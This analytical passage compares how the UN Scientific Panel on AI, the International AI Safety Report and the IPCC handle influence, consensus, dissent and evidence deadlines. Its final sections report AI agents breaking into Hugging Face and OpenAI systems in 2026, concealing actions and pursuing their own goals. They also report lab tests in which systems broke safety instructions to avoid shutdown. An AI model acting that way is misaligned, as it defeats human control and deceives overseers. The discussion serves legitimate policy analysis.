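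Governments may still influence members whom they did not choose. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists several who hold official roles at home. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions, but someone who advises a government may share its outlook anyway.

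Ressa gave the most direct testimony on this point at the Panel's first hearing before the Assembly, in June 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she said that members had felt a real pull from governments and from an industry-funded field, but had "held the line". She also said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work. Her statement is good evidence that members felt pressure, but it does little to show that the pressure had no effect, because a co-chair has every reason to tell governments that her panel resisted them.

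Before the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had met, China openly asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI expertise and infrastructure, as a "core issue". Three of the eight main findings in the Panel's Preliminary Report then dealt with the concentration of AI in a few countries and companies. This is poor evidence of China's influence, because a panel drawn from every region would probably have written about that concentration anyway.

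### Subjects and recommendations

The ban on military subjects is the best-documented case of governments limiting what the Panel can tell them. The ban grew stricter with each draft, and the Panel has interpreted it broadly, leaving out autonomous weapons as well as military misuse of chemical and biological technologies. The Panel did include the danger from non-state actors, such as terrorists, and listed it among the gaps in the evidence, noting that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

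This restriction narrows the Panel's account of AI risk without softening the statements in it, and the Panel discloses the omission plainly. Members have still addressed some questions of security. According to the United Nations, their September brief on loss of control suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a term the UN uses for war and peace.

Both AI bodies are also limited in what they can say about policy. The AI Safety Report does not recommend particular policies, and the UN Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase that appears in every draft from the second onward. This rule could soften a finding if authors left out a fact because it pointed too obviously to a particular policy. IPCC delegations can hold up a sentence that seems too prescriptive, but at the AI bodies the authors decide what counts as prescriptive.

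The rule's effect was visible when the Panel launched its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026. The US government had just allowed Anthropic to restore two models that it had forced the company to disable, and an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before their release. The co-chairs replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role. Ressa conceded that this "may sound like a cop-out" but argued that it kept the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Bengio said that recommendations would make the work very politicised and damage the Panel's ability to supply evidence (United Nations, *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General*, 2026).

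Bengio's argument is strong, because a panel that advocated licensing, for instance, would give governments that oppose licensing a reason to attack its science. The drawback is that readers have to work out for themselves how urgent a finding is. The Panel does not always follow the rule. Its Preliminary Report calls a UN-based platform for dialogue among developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", a mild policy preference that favours the Panel's own host. Nine UN staff members served as rapporteurs for the report, but nothing shows that any of them suggested the sentence.

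### Hearings, requests and the 2027 review

The co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". The first hearing took place on 19 June 2026. Delegates had three minutes to speak for a country or five for a group, after which the microphone cut off automatically. Governments did not receive the Preliminary Report until it came out on 1 July, so at the hearing they could ask for topics or emphasis but, unlike IPCC delegations, could not contest individual sentences.

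Repeated hearings could matter more for later reports. Co-chairs who return twice a year to the same governments will learn which findings irritate them. The co-chairs may also need those governments' support. At the June hearing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings like the one in Madrid, which he credited with getting the report done on time.

In its Preliminary Report, the Panel also promises to take the outcomes of the Global Dialogue into account and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This was the Panel's own offer, as the founding resolution does not give governments the power to set such tasks. Governments could use it to fill the Panel's time with harmless subjects and delay work on alarming ones. So far, events seem to have influenced the Panel's choice of subjects more than requests have. In July the Panel gave examples of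 possible thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets. Loss of control was not among them, but after the incident at OpenAI that summer it became the subject of the first brief.

The possible review in the Assembly's 82nd session has higher stakes than any single hearing. The members' terms run until 11 February 2029, but the Assembly may decide in 2027, the year the first comprehensive report is due, whether the Panel's terms of reference continue. Members who want the Panel to survive might avoid offending a majority of governments. They might equally want to prove that the world needs the Panel, and a report full of grave risks would do that better than a reassuring one. The review therefore gives members an incentive, but it is unclear whether that would make the report more or less cautious.

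### Donors and employers

The UN Panel's secretariat states that the Panel could not have done its work without its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund. Spain also co-led the negotiations over the resolution and offered to host the first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid. Donors this involved could steer the work by funding some briefs and not others, or by declining to fund the Panel again.

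A week after the report's publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that naming the donors does not rule this out. The report gives no amounts, no conditions and no split between money and help in kind, and it contains no declarations of the members' own interests. They stressed that this is "not evidence of capture". They want the Panel to pool its donations, so that no government's money is tied to a particular output, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on when members must withdraw. They have modest ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and the outlet that published their article has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

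Tucker and colleagues also criticised the Panel for a bias opposite to caution. They say the report gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which match the research agendas of some of the Panel's best-known members, and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. If they are right, the choice of members has made the report more alarming about some risks and more cautious about others.

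The secretariat is another possible channel. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to entrust it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and wanted to draw on many agencies. Yet the head of that office, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, with some staff from other agencies. Gill also has a role in the AI Safety Report, as the UN's nominee on its Expert Advisory Panel. The UN's FAQ describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and says that it does not direct the scientific work.

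Companies have a more direct presence. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm, and the UN's member list shows people at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Neznamov works at Sberbank, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company. No member's entry names OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Four members out of 40 can slow down a group that works by consensus, though they cannot win a vote on their own.

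One of the four, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, said in September that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Barral was answering a question about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Ressa and Bengio made similar points at the same event, although neither works for an AI company, where a critic would expect such views. Bengio asked for a discussion that covers both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

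The Panel's brief on loss of control came out the same day, and its strong language is the best evidence against the idea that industry members have made the Panel cautious. It concludes that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The press release sums this up by saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Google, Meta and Microsoft all build AI agents, and Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, the company at the centre of the incident. Industry members may still have softened a harsher draft.

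A dispute over the Panel's funding followed four days later. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it has assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The accusation is serious because the Panel depends on donations and has not published their terms. But conflicts of interest can range from a personal shareholding to a distant link through a foundation, and acknowledging one does not amount to admitting that it altered a finding. The brief's harsh conclusions about an incident at OpenAI are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the Panel protects the company's backers.

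Better disclosure would make such accusations easier to test. Tucker and colleagues compare three systems. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable public database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The resolution on the UN Panel does not require the UN to publish members' declarations or to bar members from working on passages about companies in which they have a stake.

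## Agreement among authors and the chair's final decision

Even authors with no ties to any government or company have to agree on what to write. When they judge a risk differently, they can all accept a sentence only if it is vague enough, and the easiest way to make it vague is to leave out whatever they disagree about most. The best-known example is the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise, which left out the most alarming part because the IPCC could not put a number on it.

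### Ice sheets in the 2007 assessment

The fourth IPCC assessment projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, compared with the last two decades of the twentieth century. The 18 cm is the low end for the scenario with the least warming, and the 59 cm is the high end for the scenario with the heaviest use of fossil fuels. The authors relied on models that could estimate how much seawater expands as it warms and how much ice melts at the surface, but not how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would slide into the sea. Some glaciers there had recently sped up. After the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke apart in 2002, for instance, the glaciers behind it flowed much faster.

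The authors assumed that ice would keep flowing at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003, and they stated in the table of projections that the numbers excluded rapid changes in ice flow. In the text they added that the upper ends would rise by 10 to 20 cm if the flow grew in proportion to warming, that they could not exclude larger values, and that they knew too little to give an upper bound. A careful reader could therefore tell that sea level might rise by more than 59 cm. But the 2001 assessment had projected 9 to 88 cm by 2100, with an allowance for uncertainty about ice on land, and someone who compared only the two ranges might conclude that the worst case had shrunk by a third.

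Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, and three colleagues criticised this treatment in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), a short article in *Science*. They argued that seeking consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then focus on the number attached to it and overlook more extreme possibilities. They thought consensus had mattered most while the basic science was being established, but that by 2007 governments had more use for a full account of the uncertainty. They wanted authors to take observations, past climates and theory as seriously as models, and to describe where they had disagreed with each other.

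Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed IPCC authors to find out how the omission came about. *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012) concerns the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. The 2001 authors had agreed that the ice sheet was very unlikely to lose much ice this century. New observations undermined that agreement, and the 2007 authors could not reach another. The article attributes this partly to the new evidence and partly to how the IPCC chose people and divided them into teams. The 2001 report had a chapter on sea level, whereas the 2007 report spread the subject over chapters on ice, the oceans and projections.

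Oppenheimer co-wrote both articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first. However, the IPCC's later choices support both. Its 2013 assessment brought back a chapter on sea level and included an estimate for rapid ice flow. The 2021 assessment included, alongside the agreed range, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, which its authors had low confidence in but could not rule out.

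The IPCC's 2007 report had a good reason to leave rapid ice flow out of its sea-level range, since no published model could quantify it. But a range that holds ice flow at its recent rate amounts to a forecast of no acceleration, which the report explicitly declined to make. The danger appears in the text but not in the range, which is the part most people quote.

### How many have to agree

In 2007 the IPCC authors had no number for ice flow. More often, authors have different numbers in mind and need a sentence that enough of them will accept, so the result depends on how many must agree.

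Suppose nine experts put the chance that some harm will occur by 2040 at 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 percent. Each accepts a statement only if it fits their own estimate. For example, the expert whose estimate is 8 percent accepts "at least 5 percent" but rejects "at least 10 percent".

| Who must accept the claim | Strongest "at least" claim | Strongest "at most" claim |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | At least 2% | At most 40% |
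| Two thirds (six of nine) | At least 8% | At most 15% |
| A simple majority (five of nine) | At least 10% | At most 10% |

The nine estimates average 15 percent, and a reader who trusts all the experts equally should use that average. Every "at least" claim in the table is lower, even under majority rule, because the few high estimates that raise the average each count as only one vote. If the harm would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is $15 billion at 15 percent and $2 billion at 2 percent, so a government that read only "at least 2 percent" could spend far too little on prevention.

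Unanimity has the opposite effect on "at most" claims, because the upper limit must be as high as the highest estimate in the group. A unanimous group that printed both limits would write "2 to 40 percent", and the midpoint of that range, 21 percent, is above the experts' average. Unanimity by itself therefore makes a statement vague rather than low. It produces caution when the authors, or the people who quote them, keep only the lower limit. This is easy to do because everyone in the group believes the risk is at least 2 percent, while only one expert believes it is as high as 40 percent.

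Group size also matters, because a new member can lower a unanimous minimum but never raise it. If a tenth expert joins and says 1 percent, the unanimous minimum falls from 2 percent to 1, while the average falls only to 13.6 percent. If the tenth expert says 60 percent instead, the minimum stays at 2 percent and the average rises to 19.5 percent. A panel of 40 that insisted on unanimity would therefore tend to make weaker minimum claims than a team of nine.

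Real authors also talk to each other. The expert at 2 percent may move up after hearing the one at 40, or the other way round, and authors can accept a mild sentence in one place in exchange for a blunt one elsewhere. The lowest estimate may even be the best one, if the sceptic is the only person who has read the crucial study. The example only shows the effect of a rule on fixed opinions, so we can't use it to judge who is right.

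### The chair of the AI Safety Report

The UK government's 2024 rulebook gave the chair the final decision on the AI Safety Report's wording if the advisers tried and failed to reach consensus. The advisers had to meet at least twice during the drafting of each report, and those who still objected to the near-final version had the right to a dissent note.

Under these rules, an adviser in the position of the 2 percent expert could not hold the whole text to 2 percent. By refusing to agree, the adviser could get a note at most. But a chair who wanted the advisers' goodwill could still concede on wording long before a formal decision.

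The right to a dissent note was also biased, because only the advisers had it. The writers assumed "shared credit", and a writer who found a passage too mild had no formal way to record that. Government nominees also have more reason to complain that a report is alarming than that it is tame, so a count of notes would probably exaggerate how often the text was too alarming. The Irish objection fits this expectation, but it is only one note.

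These decision rules applied only to the "first two iterations of the first report", meaning the interim report and the full edition of January 2025, and the rulebook called for a review before any further report. The January 2025 edition drew no widely reported dissent. For the February 2026 edition, which gave the writing team joint discretion, Bengio and colleagues state that the Expert Advisory Panel provided "technical feedback only". Their account of the process mentions neither the 2024 rulebook nor a successor, and it does not explain how the writers settled disputes among themselves. It gives advisers no right to a dissent note, and the table of contents lists no section for differing views.

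On paper, the second edition shifted some power from the chair to the writers and reduced the advisers' power. The practical change may be smaller, because a chair who oversees a report from beginning to end rarely needs to use a formal veto.

Joint discretion makes the search for agreement among writers more important, and the 2026 writers held very different views. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton has argued that AI will spread through society slowly, like earlier technologies. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, studies how AI could speed up its own development. Both could accept the report's open-ended outlook to 2030. Like the range of 2 to 40 percent in the example, that outlook is so wide that a minister learns little from it about which path to plan for.

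In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues tried to make such statements more specific by drawing on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for scenarios and forecasts. Citing someone else's forecast spares the writers from negotiating a number, and an expert can agree that a forecast exists without agreeing with it. The writers still choose which forecasts to include, so the argument moves to an earlier stage, where fewer people will notice it.

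The 2024 interim report, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, used the simpler method of reporting disagreement. It described experts as variously supporting the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress and holding different views on the risk of losing control of AI. This avoids limiting the report to what everyone accepts, because nobody has to give up an opinion. But "experts disagree" would be equally true of an evenly split group and of a group with one outlier. Under the rulebook, reports were meant to explain where and why experts disagree, and a reader would also need to know roughly how many hold each view.

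### Broad consensus at the UN Panel

The UN General Assembly resolution that founded the UN Panel gave it no rule for settling disagreements among its members. By contrast, the European Union's *Rules of procedure* (2025), an article in the regulation on its own panel of independent AI experts, requires that panel's members to adopt rules by simple majority and to review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting, including a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless somebody objects in time.

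The UN Panel therefore made up its own method while it was writing. Bengio described it at the hearing of 19 June 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Members ranked the subjects they wanted to work on and split into seven working groups, each with a volunteer facilitator who had no extra say in its decisions. Every member could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. This was meant to keep the groups from working in isolation, which was part of what had gone wrong with sea level in 2007. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to make urgent decisions about the text.

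At their meeting in Madrid in April, the members also asked what would happen if one of them disagreed strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They settled on a final sign-off, in which each member had time to read the complete text and then gave a "go" or a "no-go". The report would record any disagreement at the end but would still come out, so no single member could veto the majority. No member used the option to record a disagreement.

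| Report | Who had the final say | Who could record dissent | Known dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Report, interim (May 2024) | The chair | Advisers, in a footnote or appendix | One, from Ireland |
| AI Safety Report, first edition (January 2025) | The chair | Advisers, in a footnote or appendix | None widely reported |
| AI Safety Report, second edition (February 2026) | The writing team jointly, with ultimate responsibility on the chair | No stated right | No section for differing views |
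| UN Panel, Preliminary Report (July 2026) | The members, by broad consensus | Any member, at the end of the report | None |

The absence of dissent at the UN Panel is weak evidence that the members agreed. A sign-off covers the whole text, so a member who disliked three sentences had to accept them or publicly break with 39 colleagues after months of work. Most people in that position would sign, whether they found the report too mild or too alarming.

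In a disclaimer, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Bengio spoke of writing about the things on which a "sufficient majority" agreed. Neither gives a number, so a sufficient majority might mean 21 members or 35. In the nine-expert example, requiring two thirds instead of a simple majority lowers the minimum claim from 10 to 8 percent, and requiring near-unanimity would lower it much further.

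Ressa, the other co-chair, told the delegates that "consensus has a cost", because when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center". She asked them to read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Few leaders of a scientific assessment have said so plainly that their text understates what some of its authors think. Her two descriptions do not quite match, however, since in the example the centre of the group is 10 percent and the floor is 2. A panel that decides by majority should end up near the centre, which some members will find too high. Ressa also had a reason to make the report sound weighty, because she was introducing it before anyone outside had read it.

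Bengio gave a more specific sign of understatement when the Russian delegate asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. He answered that the report raised the question only "very briefly", and that it "deserves more". He told the Assembly that the leading companies planned to build such systems and that the share of their code written by AI had risen steadily over the past year. So the co-chair put his name to a report that hardly covered a subject he thought important and had evidence about. Disagreement among the members or lack of time may explain this. Ressa said they had had roughly a month to argue everything out.

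The published text also contains many sentences that experts with very different estimates of the risk could sign. The Panel writes that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent could accept both statements, and so could one who puts it at 40 percent. Both are true and alarming, but a government cannot judge from them how worried to be.

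Tucker and colleagues made the sharpest criticism a week after publication. They noted that the Panel describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements, but had presented a "smoothed broad consensus". They expected 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and thought the main value of such a body was in showing those disagreements. They asked the Panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it handles minority positions, and to release meeting summaries, records of deliberation and replies to outside experts. Where there was no consensus, they wanted the Panel to set out competing views side by side, with the basis for each.

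The UN Panel did have a procedure for members in the minority, since Bengio had described the sign-off three weeks earlier, but the report does not describe it. At the June hearing, the EU asked the co-chairs how the report would reflect disagreements, and the UK asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology. Ressa replied that any member could challenge wording or register that he or she could not support it, and that such dissent "stays visible". It may be visible to the other members, but the public cannot see it.

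The Panel does not show where its own members disagree, but the criticism is less fair to its treatment of disputes among other researchers. The Preliminary Report has a section on evidence gaps, which lists subjects on which the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as the effect of AI on jobs. On the economy, they acknowledge that forecasts diverge significantly, and they cite work from both ends. Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists they cite, expects AI to raise productivity by no more than 0.71 percent over ten years. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whom they also cite, describe a scenario in which output rises sharply and wages collapse.

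Smoothing can affect more than the size of a risk. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the Panel's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". He argued that it obscures the people who design and train the systems more than earlier OECD and EU definitions did, in an apparent attempt at neutrality. He found the opposite message on page 38, where the Panel calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm. A text that 40 people negotiate in seven groups can easily contain both. The definition does not make any risk look smaller, so it is not caution in the strict sense. Its effect resembles that of governments cutting figures from the IPCC's 2014 summary that showed who was responsible for emissions, but here the experts introduced the vagueness themselves.

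The strong wording of the September 2026 brief suggests that agreement among 40 people need not produce a weak text. According to the United Nations, the Panel separated what the incident at OpenAI showed from what might happen with more capable systems. This helps a group agree, because members who disagree about future systems can still describe the incident bluntly. The Panel also offered two readings of the incident. The "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Because the brief included both readings, members who weighed them differently could all sign it.

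A real event probably helped as well. Before the summer, a sceptical member could dismiss agents with goals of their own as a laboratory finding. This was harder afterwards, and the lowest estimates in the group, which limit a shared text the most, had the most room to rise. If so, a panel that works by consensus will tend to warn strongly after a danger has appeared and more weakly before, when a warning would be most useful.

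### What a chair can correct

A chair with the final say can overrule the most doubtful member, but the result then depends on the chair's judgement. In the nine-expert example, if the evidence supports a figure of 15 percent and the group picks one member at random to decide alone, that person's estimate will be off by 10 points on average, sometimes far too low and sometimes far too high. A reader who takes the unanimous "at least 2 percent" as an estimate will be 13 points too low, while the majority's 10 percent is 5 points too low.

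In this example, a chair who imposes a personal estimate does better than unanimity but worse than a majority vote. A chair does best by using the final say to print the average and the spread of opinions, over the objections of those who want to print less.

Bengio has led every edition of the AI Safety Report, so any bias in his judgement would recur in each one. Because he has publicly warned about loss of control of AI, any such bias has more likely exaggerated that risk than understated it.

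There is little sign that Bengio has used his final say to put his own views into the report. The second edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair. Its outlook to 2030 mentions AI that speeds up AI research only as an example in brackets, although Bengio told the General Assembly that this subject deserved more attention. He had more formal power over the AI Safety Report than over the UN Panel's text, yet neither gives the subject the emphasis his remarks would suggest. When delegates at the June hearing asked which risks the world underrates, he presented his answer as his own opinion, not the Panel's.

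A chair can also influence the report less visibly, by choosing who writes it. Under the 2024 rules the chair appointed the writers and the senior advisers, and a chair who picks like-minded people will seldom have to overrule them. The range of views among the 2026 writers suggests that Bengio did not do this, but the rules would not have stopped him. They also would not stop a successor who thought the risks were exaggerated. That chair could choose less worried writers and settle disputes in their favour, and the report would look just as unanimous.

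## Evidence rules, deadlines and publication cycles

Even a chair who can overrule every colleague depends on research that others have already finished, so a new danger takes a long time to reach an assessment's readers. Researchers have to notice and study the danger, peer review can add months, and the results must be ready before the evidence cut-off. The authors then finish and publish the report, and officials rely on it until the next edition appears. By then, these delays may have left the report years out of date, even if nobody softened its wording.

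Old evidence does not always make a report too mild. The price of solar panels roughly halved in 2023, so anyone who relies on the IPCC's 2022 volume on cutting emissions will probably overestimate the cost of those cuts. A delay produces caution only when the danger has grown in the meantime, or when new findings tend to be worse than old ones. Authors deserve blame for that caution only if they set their cut-off earlier than necessary, or if their evidence rules excluded good evidence that already existed.

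### Which sources count

IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed work. They may also use reports from governments, companies and research institutes, but must judge the quality of these reports themselves and make them available to reviewers. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources, and authors may not use blogs, broadcasts or personal communications. Governments tightened these rules in 2011, after critics found that the 2007 assessment falsely claimed Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The authors had relied on a report by the environmental group WWF.

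That claim was an exaggeration. Strict rules on sources work well against such claims, but they also keep out sound results that are still waiting for review. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, posted a study by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. They found that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need, had doubled about every seven months. The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference that December. If the trend held, the length had more than doubled again by then.

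The UK government's 2024 rulebook for the AI Safety Report let writers cite such work and told them to acknowledge the limitations of their evidence. The UN Panel's founding resolution limits the Panel to existing research but sets no standard for sources.

Looser evidence rules let in reassuring results as well as alarming ones. On jobs, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, who found a relative decline of roughly 15 percent in the employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. Both are working papers, so a strict preference for peer-reviewed research would have disadvantaged them equally.

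The Panel wrote its Preliminary Report in about three months, and parts of it show signs of haste. To support a statement that AI tools have improved learning where teachers were well prepared, the report cites a 2017 article by Julian Cristia and colleagues on One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave schoolchildren computers. The article is not about AI tools. The error is small and favours optimism about AI, and a slower process would probably have caught it.

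### Cut-off dates in the sixth assessment

For the IPCC's sixth assessment, authors could rely on a paper only if a journal had accepted it by the cut-off date. The last column of the table gives the range of dates in the four timetables that governments are considering for the seventh assessment, as Bomzan lists them.

| Volume | Evidence cut-off | Publication | Next edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science | 31 January 2021 | 9 August 2021 | April or May 2028 |
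| Impacts and adaptation | 1 September 2021 | 28 February 2022 | July 2028 to April 2029 |
| Cutting emissions | 11 October 2021 | 4 April 2022 | September 2028 to July 2029 |

Each volume came out about six months after its cut-off for new research, so it could miss something important. In late June 2021, six weeks before the physical-science volume appeared, a heatwave broke Canada's temperature record by more than 4°C. Any research on it came too late to be included. The Synthesis Report of March 2023 drew on the earlier volumes, so its newest physical science was more than two years old.

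The wait for the next edition matters far more. The IPCC publishes assessments every five to seven years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN fails to agree on climate science report* (2026). The physical-science volumes appeared in 2007, 2013 and 2021, gaps of six and eight years. The evidence in the 2021 volume will be more than seven years old by the time the next one replaces it.

Since 2023 a group outside the IPCC, led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds, has recalculated the main IPCC indicators every year using the IPCC's methods. The IPCC's sixth assessment estimated that the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C was 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020. Forster's group estimated 250 billion from the start of 2023. Emissions in those three years explain about half of the drop, and revised estimates explain most of the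 rest. Because governments have not approved these updates, the older and more reassuring figure carries more weight in negotiations.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes in time for the second global stocktake, which ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. These countries argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, make reviews less burdensome, leave time to fill gaps in the science and allow more countries to take part.

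Some of these countries export a lot of oil and gas and would benefit from a stocktake without fresh science. That motive does not fit Kenya, and the argument about participation has merit, since researchers in poorer countries often have less time and money for reviews. But the poorest countries as a group take the opposite position. A Pacific island envoy told Carbon Brief it was a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying the reports.

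Two of the four timetables would deliver all three volumes before COP33, another would deliver two, and the slowest would deliver only the physical-science volume. Even the fastest would be late for part of the stocktake, because the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028 and no timetable would have more than the physical-science volume ready by then.

The fast options may no longer be possible. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that publishing in time would require a decision by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In December governments postponed that decision until their March session. Carbon Brief has also heard that their December agreement lets work continue only until that session and leaves other milestones undecided.

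A later cut-off lets an assessment include more research, but a few extra months of papers add little to one that covers seven years. If a volume misses the 2028 stocktake, the next one is not until 2033. Governments that want a weaker report can therefore gain a good deal from delay, without arguing over its wording.

### How fast evidence on AI ages

The AI bodies publish much more often than the IPCC. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 for the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a gap of about two months. They finished writing the previous edition on 5 December 2024, so its evidence was 14 months old when the new one replaced it.

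Fourteen months is much shorter than seven years, but the subject also changes faster. If a quantity doubles every *d* months, its current value is 2^(*m*/*d*) times a figure that is *m* months old. The UN Panel's Preliminary Report gives a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete. The current value is therefore four times a 14-month-old figure if the doubling time is seven months, and about eleven times if it is four. With a two-month gap, the true value on the day of publication is already 22 to 41 percent higher than the printed one.

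The world, by comparison, is warming by about 0.25°C per decade, so a seven-year-old figure for global warming is too low by slightly less than 0.2°C, which is less than a fifth of the warming so far. By this measure, a yearly report on AI can be more out of date than an IPCC report at the end of its cycle.

Readers can correct for a report's age if they know the trend, so a report that gives only the present level becomes misleading sooner. Bengio and colleagues gave a trend when they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. However, task length does not measure risk, and some capabilities improve more slowly.

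### The note on o3 and the key updates

Writing of the first full AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. The UK government published the report on 29 January 2025 with an added note by its chair, Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the field's hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. On one test of abstract reasoning, he wrote, it had reached a level that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach.

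Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the report's risk assessment. He added that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew how well o3 worked in practice.

The note was possible because the chair had the final say. At the IPCC, a co-chair who learned of a breakthrough after governments had accepted a volume could mention it in a speech but not in the report. The note corrected only the general picture, so an official who turned straight to the chapter on cyberattacks would have found a risk assessment that did not account for o3.

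The note also depended entirely on figures from OpenAI, and independent testers later measured a lower score for the released model on one of the mathematics tests. If the note had treated OpenAI's figures as settled, it would have replaced a possible understatement with an overstatement. Bengio largely avoided this by including a caveat about real-world performance.

In autumn 2025 the team replaced such improvised notes with "key updates", short reports published between the yearly editions. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. The October update cut the longest wait for new evidence on capabilities from 14 months to about ten.

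### The September 2026 brief

The UN Panel has gone further by publishing thematic briefs between its annual reports. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, and into parts of OpenAI's own systems, were active between May and July 2026, so the Preliminary Report of 1 July came too early to assess the incident. The Panel issued its first brief on 21 September instead of waiting for its 2027 report.

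The Panel promises to post updates to the unedited brief on the same web page and list the earlier versions below, so readers will be able to see what has changed. This suits a subject where the facts are still emerging, but officials who read the first version may never see the corrections.

The Panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an independent investigation by METR and wider research. The company disclosures are the weakest of these sources, because a company under scrutiny decides what to disclose. METR's investigation partly makes up for this.

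The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not predict severe loss of control or estimate how likely it is or when it might happen. But the members say that stopping these agents does not prove that people will keep control of more capable ones, and they explain how the same mechanisms could lead to more serious harm. They find that greater capability can help an AI system that pursues the wrong goals spot loopholes and conceal what it is doing.

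In the United Nations press release, Bengio named three conditions for loss of control: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said that researchers had long warned about this combination and that all three conditions came together in a real system that summer. The Preliminary Report had already described laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, so the incident mostly confirmed a known danger.

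The February edition of the AI Safety Report stated that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In September, the Panel found no assurance that humans could reliably control even current AI agents. The difference is due partly to new evidence and partly to definitions. The Safety Report defined loss of control as situations with "no clear path to regaining control". The Panel's definition is easier to meet because it covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The February statement may have been right by its own definition, but by September it sounded more reassuring than a minister would have wanted.

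### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel both describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting on thin evidence and waiting too long. The Safety Report gives the two mistakes equal weight and warns that early action may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. The UN Panel puts more emphasis on the danger of waiting.

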